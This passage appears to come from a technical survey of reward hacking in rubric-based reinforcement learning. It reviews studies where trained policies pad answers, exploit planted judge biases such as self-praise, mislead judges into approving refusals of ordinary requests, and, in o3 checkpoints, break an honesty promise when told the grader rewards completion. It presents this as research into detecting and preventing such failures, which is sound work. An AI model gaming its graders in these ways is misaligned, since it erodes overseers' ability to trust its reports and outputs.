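For that medical run, the panel compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

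| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were more complete but worse in every other respect. All three judges preferred the original overall, on between 68% and 73% of prompts. (The 78.4% comes from combining their ratings.)

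The judges without the rubric still had instructions that affected the result. They had to rate conciseness and relevance separately, and to score a shorter, fully accurate answer above one that listed many items and got several wrong. These instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they favour the original model's shorter answers. A judge with different instructions might have preferred the trained policy more often.

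Overall quality fell less after training with the strong judge than with the weak one (0.95 versus 2.26 points in medicine, and 0.31 versus 1.65 in science). Even in the strong-judge science run, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine with a newer policy, Qwen3-4B, and three training runs per setting. Two judges that were not given a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they had a clear preference.

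In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of such pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. Both judges strongly preferred the trained model in creative and other writing. The evidence that rubric training makes answers worse is therefore strongest in medicine.

### What the rubric rewards

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics gave too much weight to including things. They used a model to classify 12,956 rubric items from the 500 medical prompts. Presence-based items reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Absence-based items require the answer to avoid errors or other unwanted content. In Dana's rubric, "alleges nothing that the post doesn't contain" is absence-based and carries 23% of the weight. In the medical rubrics, such items had only 8.6% of the weight, while presence-based items had 90.2%:

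| What the item checks | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists the required things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Uses a suitable style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based items** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
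| Makes no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids specified content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based items** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The biggest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a policy can satisfy by adding the same sentence to every answer. It is easy to list facts that an answer should contain, but much harder to predict every way it could be misleading, bloated or irrelevant.

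The average answer also grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. As answers to the same prompt satisfied more presence-based items over training, they tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of these items satisfied (−0.01). These extra false claims therefore seem to have come from answers containing more claims, rather than from each claim being less reliable.

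This evidence is correlational because these changes happened together during training, and none of the runs tested whether changing the balance of the rubric would change the answers. Something else about training could have made the answers both longer and better at satisfying presence-based items.

The HealthBench comparison doesn't settle the question either. On HealthBench prompts, the policy's overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues note that smaller effects there are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give absence-based items 22.5% of the weight. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges that gave this rating didn't see them, so the smaller decline must have another cause, such as the prompts.

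### Testing the explanation

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, ran the missing test by changing the reward while using the same base model and medical rubrics. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's, using Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt without a rubric:

| Reward | Share of rubric weight earned | Wins against the original model | Average length in characters |
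|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence-based items | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general items added, against unnecessary and false content | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric score combined with precision | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Increasing the weight of absence-based items barely helped, so the imbalance in weights can't be the whole explanation. Adding general items against padding and errors did no better, possibly because each added item is scored yes or no for the whole answer. If every rollout in a group contains some padding, they all fail the item, and GRPO gets no signal from it.

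The last reward also measures precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct, so removing a useless sentence can raise the score. Its success is evidence that the standard reward fails to discourage unnecessary and false content. But precision also closely matches the judging criteria in the evaluation prompt, so a large gain on that evaluation is less surprising.

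The way the trainer adds up the items matters too. Under a weighted sum, minor points can make up for missing the most important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and rescoring them:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward, in points |
|---|---|
| Rewording that keeps the meaning | about +1 |
| Naming a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
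| Adding an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Deleting the key recommendation | −0.9 |

A policy could therefore drop its key recommendation, name one extra item and still score about 6 points higher. After the policy was trained on this reward, its score on HealthBench's own rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria that doctors had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria include whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

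The researchers then changed only how the reward combined the items, without rewording them. When they grouped the items and gave credit for a group only if the answer satisfied every item in it, the score on the doctors' criteria was 34.9, about a third of the way back to the untrained model's level. When the judge instead read the whole list and gave one rating, the score was 36.7. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter, but the score was only 27.1.

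These results varied by only a few points across the three training runs, much less than the 28-point drop. The weighted sum therefore accounts for part of the damage, but none of these changes restored the policy's original performance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that assigned the scores, agreed with doctors' labels slightly less than doctors agreed with one another.

### Rubrics for questions the evidence can't answer

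A rubric can also reward the wrong answer directly. Suppose a moderator has to say whether Dana's critic has harassed her before, but the case file contains only one post. The honest answer is that the file doesn't contain enough information to tell. A rubric that gives points for a firm yes or no would penalise that answer and reward a guess.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks, each with a question that calls for a definite answer and a small set of documents that can't support one. In some tasks the evidence is too weak, and in others the sources conflict or the question rests on a false premise. Each task also has a certificate, hidden from the rubric writer, that lists what an honest answer must include and what it mustn't claim.

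In the test, a model writes a rubric from the question and documents. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores that answer and a prepared honest one. Opus 5 then checks the attacker's answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

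One task is to give a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents include no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence for hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one item for answering "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100. The honest answer, that the documents didn't support any probability, scored 36.

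The researchers tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 of the tasks. The share of rubrics that were exploited ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. Rubrics were exploited most often on tasks with insufficient evidence, where the rate was 52% to 60% for three Claude models. None of those three models' rubrics were exploited on the false-premise tasks. The models seem to recognise a false premise more easily than a question that the documents don't answer.

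On 45 especially hard tasks, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. These rates don't represent typical tasks, because the team chose tasks on which at least two of three earlier rubric writers had failed. Adding a general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rates for three models, from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36%, and from 67% to 49%. Rubrics written from the certificates had no failures, but this is partly because the final check used the same certificates.

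The rates also depend heavily on which model does the final check. For one set of 45 rubrics and attacks, the exploitation rate was 33% when Opus 5 checked the answers, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers didn't establish which model was most accurate. They also found a few of the prepared honest answers failed to meet their own certificates.

These figures describe an attacker that reads the rubric and tries to exploit it. In a smaller test without an attacker, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks. On the 13 tasks where it wrote at least one honest answer, the highest-scoring answer was always honest. On the other five, all its answers violated the certificate, so no rubric could have selected an honest one. Choosing by rubric score gave a dishonest answer 28% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing at random. The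 study didn't train a policy on these rubrics, and reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers much harder than picking the best of five does.

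## How a policy finds and exploits a judge's biases

Suppose the judge that scores justifications for the ruling on Dana's post gives a few extra points to any answer that asserts its own quality. A justification that ends "This fully explains the decision" would then score higher than the same justification without that line. The rubric doesn't mention this preference and nobody has told the policy about it, but the policy can still learn it through training.

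Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the sum of three terms:

$$J(x, y) = q(x, y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of output $y$ for prompt $x$, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking happens when average $B$ rises during training while average $q$ stays flat or falls. If a judge regularly misapplies a criterion in the same direction, as in the previous section, that error is also part of $B$.

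### Why training climbs the bias term

Noise has no connection to the text, so a phrase that gains from it in one group of rollouts loses from it in another, and over many groups the effect mostly cancels. A bias favours the same feature every time. In this invented group of four justifications, the judge adds 0.5 for self-praise, and only C contains any:

| Rollout | True quality | Advantage from quality alone | Judge's score | Advantage from the judge's score |
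|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.41 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.96 |
| C (praises itself) | 0.4 | −1.41 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.96 |

The worst justification gets the largest push upwards, and two better ones become less likely.

How quickly self-praise then spreads depends on how common it already is. Imagine an idealised policy that can adjust the probability of each output separately, with each probability growing in proportion to that output's advantage. If a share $p$ of outputs has a feature and those outputs have an average advantage of $\bar A$, then

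$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\, p\, \bar A$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a constant $\bar A$, a feature that starts in 1 output in 1,000 takes nearly four times as long to reach 20% of outputs as one that starts in 5%. A feature that never appears can't spread at all.

This is a form of the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to relate the change in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. It also applies to features that the reward ignores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a toy policy with GRPO on a reward that depended only on the quality of the policy's actions. A trait with no effect on the reward became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones.

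Similar reasoning has predicted the results of larger training runs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning, combined with its advantage under the reward, predicted its later course better than that frequency alone. The report also derives that reward rises in proportion to its standard deviation within groups. With one constant fitted on a single run, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains of individual reward components across 318 runs. The formula does not distinguish spread due to quality from spread due to bias.

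### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody can observe $q$ or $B$ separately, and a real judge has many biases at once. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), which adds one known bias to a judge's score:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

One judge uses a rubric to give the clean score. A second judge checks only for the planted feature and sets $b$ to 1 if it finds it and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately. "Clean" means only that the score lacks the planted bias. The first judge is also a language model and has its own faults.

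The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The team planted four biases, one per run:

- **Wording:** the judge favours particular words or phrases.
- **Tone:** the judge favours blessings and similar warm or reassuring closing remarks.
- **Self-praise:** the judge favours answers that commend themselves.
- **Format:** the judge favours a set structure, which in one run was a three-part layout.

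They tried each bias on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following prompts, and on the medical conversations in HealthBench, which made eight runs.

The team used two signals to determine when hacking began. The first is the average gap between the biased and clean scores. With a bonus of 0.5, this gap is half the share of outputs that have the planted feature. The second is how often a text-matching program finds the feature among outputs with a biased score of at least 0.99. Onset is the first step at which both signals, smoothed over five steps, pass their thresholds. The team tried twelve pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and frequencies from 15% to 30%, and used the most common onset step.

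The second signal adds less information than it seems to, because an output with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to enter the high-scoring group, while an output without it needs 0.99. The feature is therefore bound to be over-represented in that group. Both signals can also appear without a fall in the clean score, so onset marks when the shortcut has spread to roughly a fifth of outputs, which may be before or after it does any harm.

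### Which biases the policy finds first

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, with onsets from step 68 to step 478:

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Wording | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Wording | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
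| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

The odds ratio measures whether good answers, those with a clean score above 0.5, already tended to have the feature during the first 60 steps. It is the odds that a good answer has the feature, divided by the odds that any other answer does. A ratio above 1 means that good answers had the feature more often. With a ratio of 0.53, if 20% of the other answers contained self-praise, about 12% of the good ones would.

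Within each task, the policy found biases with a higher odds ratio sooner. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the hitchhiking effect. Training that rewards good answers also makes the features that accompany them more common, so many answers already contain those features by the time the bonus matters. If a feature mostly accompanies bad answers, the same training makes it less common, and the bonus has to overcome that pressure first.

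The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on six runs. If the onset order were random, it would match the ratio order for all three biases in both tasks about once in 36 tries. The orders don't match when the two tasks are ranked together, since wording on VerInstruct has the highest ratio but only the third-earliest onset. The earliest onset came only eight steps after the measuring window closed, so the feature may already have been spreading during the window.

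Self-praise may also have been delayed by some 400 steps because it was rare at first. An odds ratio doesn't show how common a feature was at the start, and a rare feature takes longer to spread even if its advantage is large. A low odds ratio alone doesn't obviously account for the delay, because self-praising answers that scored 0.2 lower on quality would still come out 0.3 ahead after the bonus. The team tested bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 in some settings. Larger bonuses generally brought the onset forward without changing the order, which fits either explanation.

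The team suggests that rarity also explains why two runs showed no hacking (tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench). Instruction-following answers, for example, seldom include a blessing. If one rollout in 1,000 contains the feature, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will include an example, and the bonus has nothing to reinforce in the other groups. The policy might still have found these biases in a longer run.

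Chance probably plays a part as well. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a self-described toy project, had a 2-billion-parameter model grade its own answers from 0 to 9 with no criteria and used those grades as the reward. All 60 runs started from the same model but led to different behaviours. In some runs the model claimed feelings, in one it produced strings of hyphenated words, and in another it praised its own answers as complete and well structured. With real judges, a policy might likewise find a different bias on a second run.

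### Patterns that are hard to produce

Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format shortcut on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the three-part layout spread slowly because it was hard for a small model to write. They asked the untrained Qwen3-4B 300 times for each pattern. It produced the wording every time, the tone in 99% of attempts, the self-praise in 95% and the three-part layout in 66%. This supports their explanation, though the slow spread occurred in only one run.

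Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how fast the rewarded behaviour spread after onset. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would help explain this, because the size of the bonus largely cancels out when the bonus accounts for most of the difference in reward between rollouts. Behaviour that exploits a small bias in a real judge could therefore spread nearly as fast as behaviour that exploits a large one, once the policy's rollouts are otherwise about equally good.

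### The damage, and how to spot it in the logs

The team then tested the trained models on HealthBench and on IFBench, a test of instruction following. The dashes mark the settings where no hacking appeared:

| Reward in training | HealthBench, after medical training | IFBench, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Clean judge | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Bias for wording | 44.4 | 27.3 |
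| Bias for tone | 43.2 | – |
| Bias for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |
| Bias for format | – | 27.3 |

Every planted bias led to worse results than clean training. Self-praise did the most harm on both tests, even though the policy found it last. The wording run on HealthBench would be the easiest to misread in practice, because its score still rose by 1.6 points. A developer without a clean run for comparison might take that for modest success, but training with the clean judge raised the score by 4.6 points.

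Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which an LLM judge compares pairs of chat responses, did not reveal much of this damage. The untrained model scored 10.3, and the model trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias scored 10.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may give higher scores to the same patterns that the planted biases rewarded.

An agent called RHDA is designed to find when the policy starts exploiting the bias, using the training logs. It has access to each step's prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or any hint of the planted bias. The agent compares early outputs with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and writes code to count it. It then narrows the search to the steps where the count starts to rise. The comparison over time matters because a kind closing remark looks normal in a single medical answer, and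 the problem is visible only when nearly every answer has one.

When the agent ran on Qwen3.5-plus, its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, 82 of them in the format run, where the hacking emerged gradually. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 steps on the same model and by 269 to 420 steps on three Claude models. A simpler monitor, which read three outputs at each of 16 steps without comparing steps or running code, missed hacking in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores didn't help.

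All six runs contained hacking, so this test doesn't measure false alarms. Each run had just one planted bias, with a bonus worth half a point. A real judge's biases are likely to be smaller and mixed together, and separating them could be much harder.

The mechanism should carry over to judgement tasks more reliably than the numbers, because any justification can include a stock phrase, a warm closing or a line of self-praise. In the tournament of moral arguments, the reward favoured words such as "must" and "should" without improving the policy's moral judgement. The step at which exploitation begins depends on the policy, the size of the bias and how often the feature appears at the start of training. Unlike CHERRL's policies, a moderation policy also has a label to match, but when every rollout in a group has the right verdict, the judge's preferences alone determine the update.

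### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons before it scores might be harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, who trained judges with the squared-distance reward described earlier, tested this. They had a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, score about 164,000 chat responses from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. Some of these smaller judges were trained to give a score immediately. Others were trained to reason first, by imitating the reference judge's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning.

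After training, judges with and without reasoning looked about equally good on fixed responses. On an agreement scale where 100 is perfect, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 85.9 and 89.3.

The judges had very different effects when the team used them to train three small policy models from the Llama and Qwen families with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. With judges that didn't reason, most policies eventually earned close to the maximum of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting too far from the original model prevented the fall.

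With the reasoning judges, scores from the reference judge rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. The policies passed the usual test, in which a stronger judge checks the results, even though one of the Llama policies was consistently declining ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. The team found this by reading 100 of that policy's outputs. Several rewrites of the reference judge's instructions, aimed specifically at this behaviour, failed to stop it.

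The outputs also misled a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares two responses, this 8-billion-parameter policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time, slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and not far behind OpenAI's o3. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. It also relied on misleading the judge. The two Qwen policies trained with the scoring judges did less well on the benchmark, so policies don't always learn to mislead a new judge this effectively.

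### Why a second judge can miss the problem

The follow-up experiments suggest that showing reasoning judges the reference judge's reasoning made the difference. When the team trained them with reinforcement learning alone, without that reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement fell by less than a point, to 85.1, but policies trained against it hacked in the ordinary way, with high scores from the training judge and low ones from the reference judge. Giving a non-reasoning judge rubrics written by the reference judge raised its agreement to 89.7, the highest of any judge that scored single responses, but policies trained against it still hacked in the same way.

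The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. Hacking was worse with judges that imitated short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, than with judges that averaged 200, and judges that averaged 982 gave the best results on average.

Imitating the reference judge's reasoning at length may have passed on its blind spots along with its standards. Suppose the training judge and the reference judge share some biases, $B_s$, and each has others of its own, $B_t$ and $B_r$. Leaving out noise, their scores are

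$$J_{\text{train}} = q + B_s + B_t, \qquad J_{\text{ref}} = q + B_s + B_r$$

and the difference between them is

$$J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{ref}} = B_t - B_r$$

The shared biases, $B_s$, cancel out of the gap between the two judges' scores. A policy that exploits $B_t$ widens this gap, which is how researchers usually detect hacking. A policy that exploits $B_s$ raises both scores together, which looks the same as a real improvement in $q$. On this reading, using reasoning judges removed much of $B_t$, and the policies then learned to exploit $B_s$. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it would account for the policies that both judges overrated.

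A high score from another LLM judge is therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved, even if that judge is a different model and uses a different format. GPT-4.1 differed in both ways, but it and the reference judge are both OpenAI models, so they may share more biases than judges from different companies would. Using judges from several companies, as the panel in the previous section did, may reduce the overlap but doesn't remove it. A low score from a second judge is more informative because it shows that at least one judge is wrong.

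Anyone reading the outputs would have caught this case at once, because the requested essays were missing. A misleading justification in a judgement task could be much harder to spot. It would still give a verdict and reasons, and a reader would have to know the rule and the case to see that the reasons were bad.

### A habit or a picture of the grader

A policy that ends every answer with a kind word may have learned only that habit, or it may have learned to infer what its grader rewards and supply it. The two are hard to tell apart while the grader stays the same. A new grader would distinguish them, because only a policy that tracked its grader would change its behaviour to suit the new one.

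In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this second tendency reward-seeking, which they define as how far a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, the team from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed the model's beliefs and checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

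In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour to see whether they followed the grader's wishes or the leaders'. They used fine-tuning because a model might disbelieve such claims in its prompt or recognise that it was being tested.

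An equivalent test for Dana's post would teach one copy of the policy that the grader favors strict rulings and the platform wants lenient ones, and teach the other copy the reverse. If both copies ruled the way they were told the grader favors, the policy would be basing its rulings on the grader's preferences as well as the post.

The models were checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, in a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking the promise:

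| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The later checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it was given any documents as it did after documents saying that the grader rewarded completion. Most of the change therefore came from the opposite belief, which made the model far more honest. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward.

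The growing effect was mostly specific to the grader, which suggests that later checkpoints weren't just absorbing documents better. The team tested this with three matters of programming style, such as whether to use double quotes, across 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents put the grader in conflict with users or developers, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly on average, though the trend varied between tasks. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties.

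Training a model to hack its rewards also made it more responsive to the grader's supposed preference. A version of GPT-OSS-120B trained this way shifted towards that preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This suggests that a policy rewarded for exploiting one grader can become more responsive to graders in general.

In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't replicate the effect. A small project on one model can't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards won't always produce reward-seeking.

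### Why reward-seeking might spread

A reward-seeking policy that predicts its grader correctly gives the same answers, and earns the same reward, as a policy that does what its developers intended. Training can therefore penalise reward-seeking only when the policy predicts its grader wrongly. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues point out, adding more kinds of training task may not remove reward-seeking.

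More varied training might even encourage reward-seeking, in which the policy works out what the grader wants. A habit such as writing a three-part answer earns reward only where some judge likes that layout, while reward-seeking can earn reward on every task. If training is divided equally among 100 kinds of task, each with its own useful habit, it reinforces each habit in 1% of the batches but can reinforce reward-seeking in all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a mathematical toy model. In that model, enough variety makes reward-seeking prevail over the individual habits even if it starts out very unlikely, and the variety required follows roughly a power law in its starting probability.

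Testing such arguments on real models requires measuring what makes each trait more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that change how often a trait appears, and checks it on several training pipelines. Researchers could use such measurements to compare explanations for the rise of reward-seeking in a run like o3's, where the published results show the rise but not its cause.

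None of the reward-seeking results comes from a judgement task. The o3 tests involved programming and a promise made during coding work. If the argument about variety is right, a model trained on one platform's rules with one judge is more likely to learn particular habits than a general picture of its grader. But developers rarely start from scratch, and a moderation model built from a general model that has already been through long and varied reinforcement learning could inherit reward-seeking. A borderline post like Dana's would then leave it plenty of room to give the ruling it predicts the judge will score highly.

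## Making the reward harder to exploit

A stronger training judge gives less false credit, and trainers can use the self-internalization gap or an agent that reads the logs to decide when to stop. Other remedies aim to make longer training safe by changing the rubric, changing how judges apply it, or adding an opponent that looks for faults. They target the three problems from the last two sections: false credit for rubric items (judge error), omissions from the rubric (rubric gaps), and judge preferences that no item mentions (judge bias).

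### Scoring a random part of the rubric

A shortcut that satisfies a rubric item earns the same reward at every step, so training keeps reinforcing it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, interrupt this by removing a random share of the items from the reward at each step:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j m_j\, w_j}$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if the trainer keeps item $j$ and 0 if it drops it, and at least three items always remain. All rollouts for a prompt share the same selection because GRPO compares them. The judge still grades the whole list in one call, so the method adds almost no compute.

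In the five-item rubric for Dana's post, rollout D outscored rollout A only because it quoted the offending line. If the trainer drops two items at random, that lead disappears in four of the ten possible selections. Rollout A outscored rollout B on two items, so its lead disappears only in the one selection that drops both. Dropout therefore makes an advantage less reliable when it depends on a single item. Yang, Guo and colleagues derive the same pattern mathematically, but they treat it as motivation for the method, not as an established explanation of their results.

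The method doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a single item that matters. Rollout A beat rollout C only because C alleged a threat that wasn't in the post, so C also avoids its penalty in four of the ten selections. A trainer could exempt such items from dropout, but the study didn't test this.

The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. They tested the policies on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table gives the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

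| Items dropped | HealthBench-Hard, best score | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, best score | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. Even with half the items dropped, the ResearchQA score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

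The largest late gains were 7 points on ResearchQA and 3 points on HealthBench-Hard. The HealthBench-Hard gain, which comes from the 4-billion-parameter model, is doubtful. That model scored 23.2% without dropout and 26.2% with half the items dropped, but a second run with the same dropout setting scored 23.1%. Most of the other results come from single runs.

The best dropout rate is also uncertain. On the medical task, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.7% at a dropout rate of 20%, 29.2% at 30%, 28.5% at 40%, 30.1% at 50% and 27.7% at 60%. The team recommends rates of 30–50%. A method that instead gave more weight to the rubric items on which rollouts differed scored 27.0%, which was worse than using the unmodified rubric.

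Many rubrics contain overlapping items, which weakens dropout. One medical rubric had three items about the age after which a childhood elbow injury becomes rare. If each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only an eighth of the time, and any that remains rewards much the same content. Block dropout groups items with similar wording and drops them together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, and averaging both runs of each method reduces it to less than 1 point.

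### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout can't reward a quality that the rubric never mentions. To find such gaps, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, attack each rubric before training starts, much as the attacker did in *ImpossibleRubrics*, and then repair it. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats four steps:

1. An attacker reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to satisfy every item while failing the task.
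2. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge that can't see the rubric checks that the answer has a serious defect.
3. A repair agent revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The system keeps the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new items.

The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

For Dana's post, an attacker could write that the exception for criticising a public job "covers only elected officials". This misreads the rule, but it gives a reason why the exception doesn't apply, so a lenient judge could credit the item. A repaired item would name the right reason, which is that the exception protects criticism, but the post also asks readers to contact her.

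The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine sets, RubricArmor picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, so having concrete examples seems to matter. On one benchmark, the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 items.

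Clearer rubric items also reduced judge error. With GPT-4o-mini applying the rubrics, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 63.4% to 71.5%, probably because the judge needs less knowledge when an item states the fact to look for.

The team then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 user requests, and RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 measures. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which an LLM compares responses, rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 30.2% using the unrepaired rubrics. The best rival method did slightly better than RubricArmor before the length correction and worse after it. This suggests that the repaired rubrics gave less reward to padding, but the study didn't compare a training judge with a reference judge during training, which would test for hacking more directly.

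Each prompt needs several rounds of model calls, though these run only once. More seriously, the attacker, the quality judge and the repair agents all use the same model, so a defect this model can't recognise will stay in the rubric. An attack also counts only if the defect seriously harms the answer. Mild padding might not count, even though padding was a large part of the problem in the medical runs described earlier.

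### Updating the rubric during training

A rubric repaired before training may still miss what the policy eventually does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to revise rubrics during training. Rezaei and colleagues add new items by comparing the policy's answers with reference answers. Ding and colleagues' EvoRubrics trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the policy.

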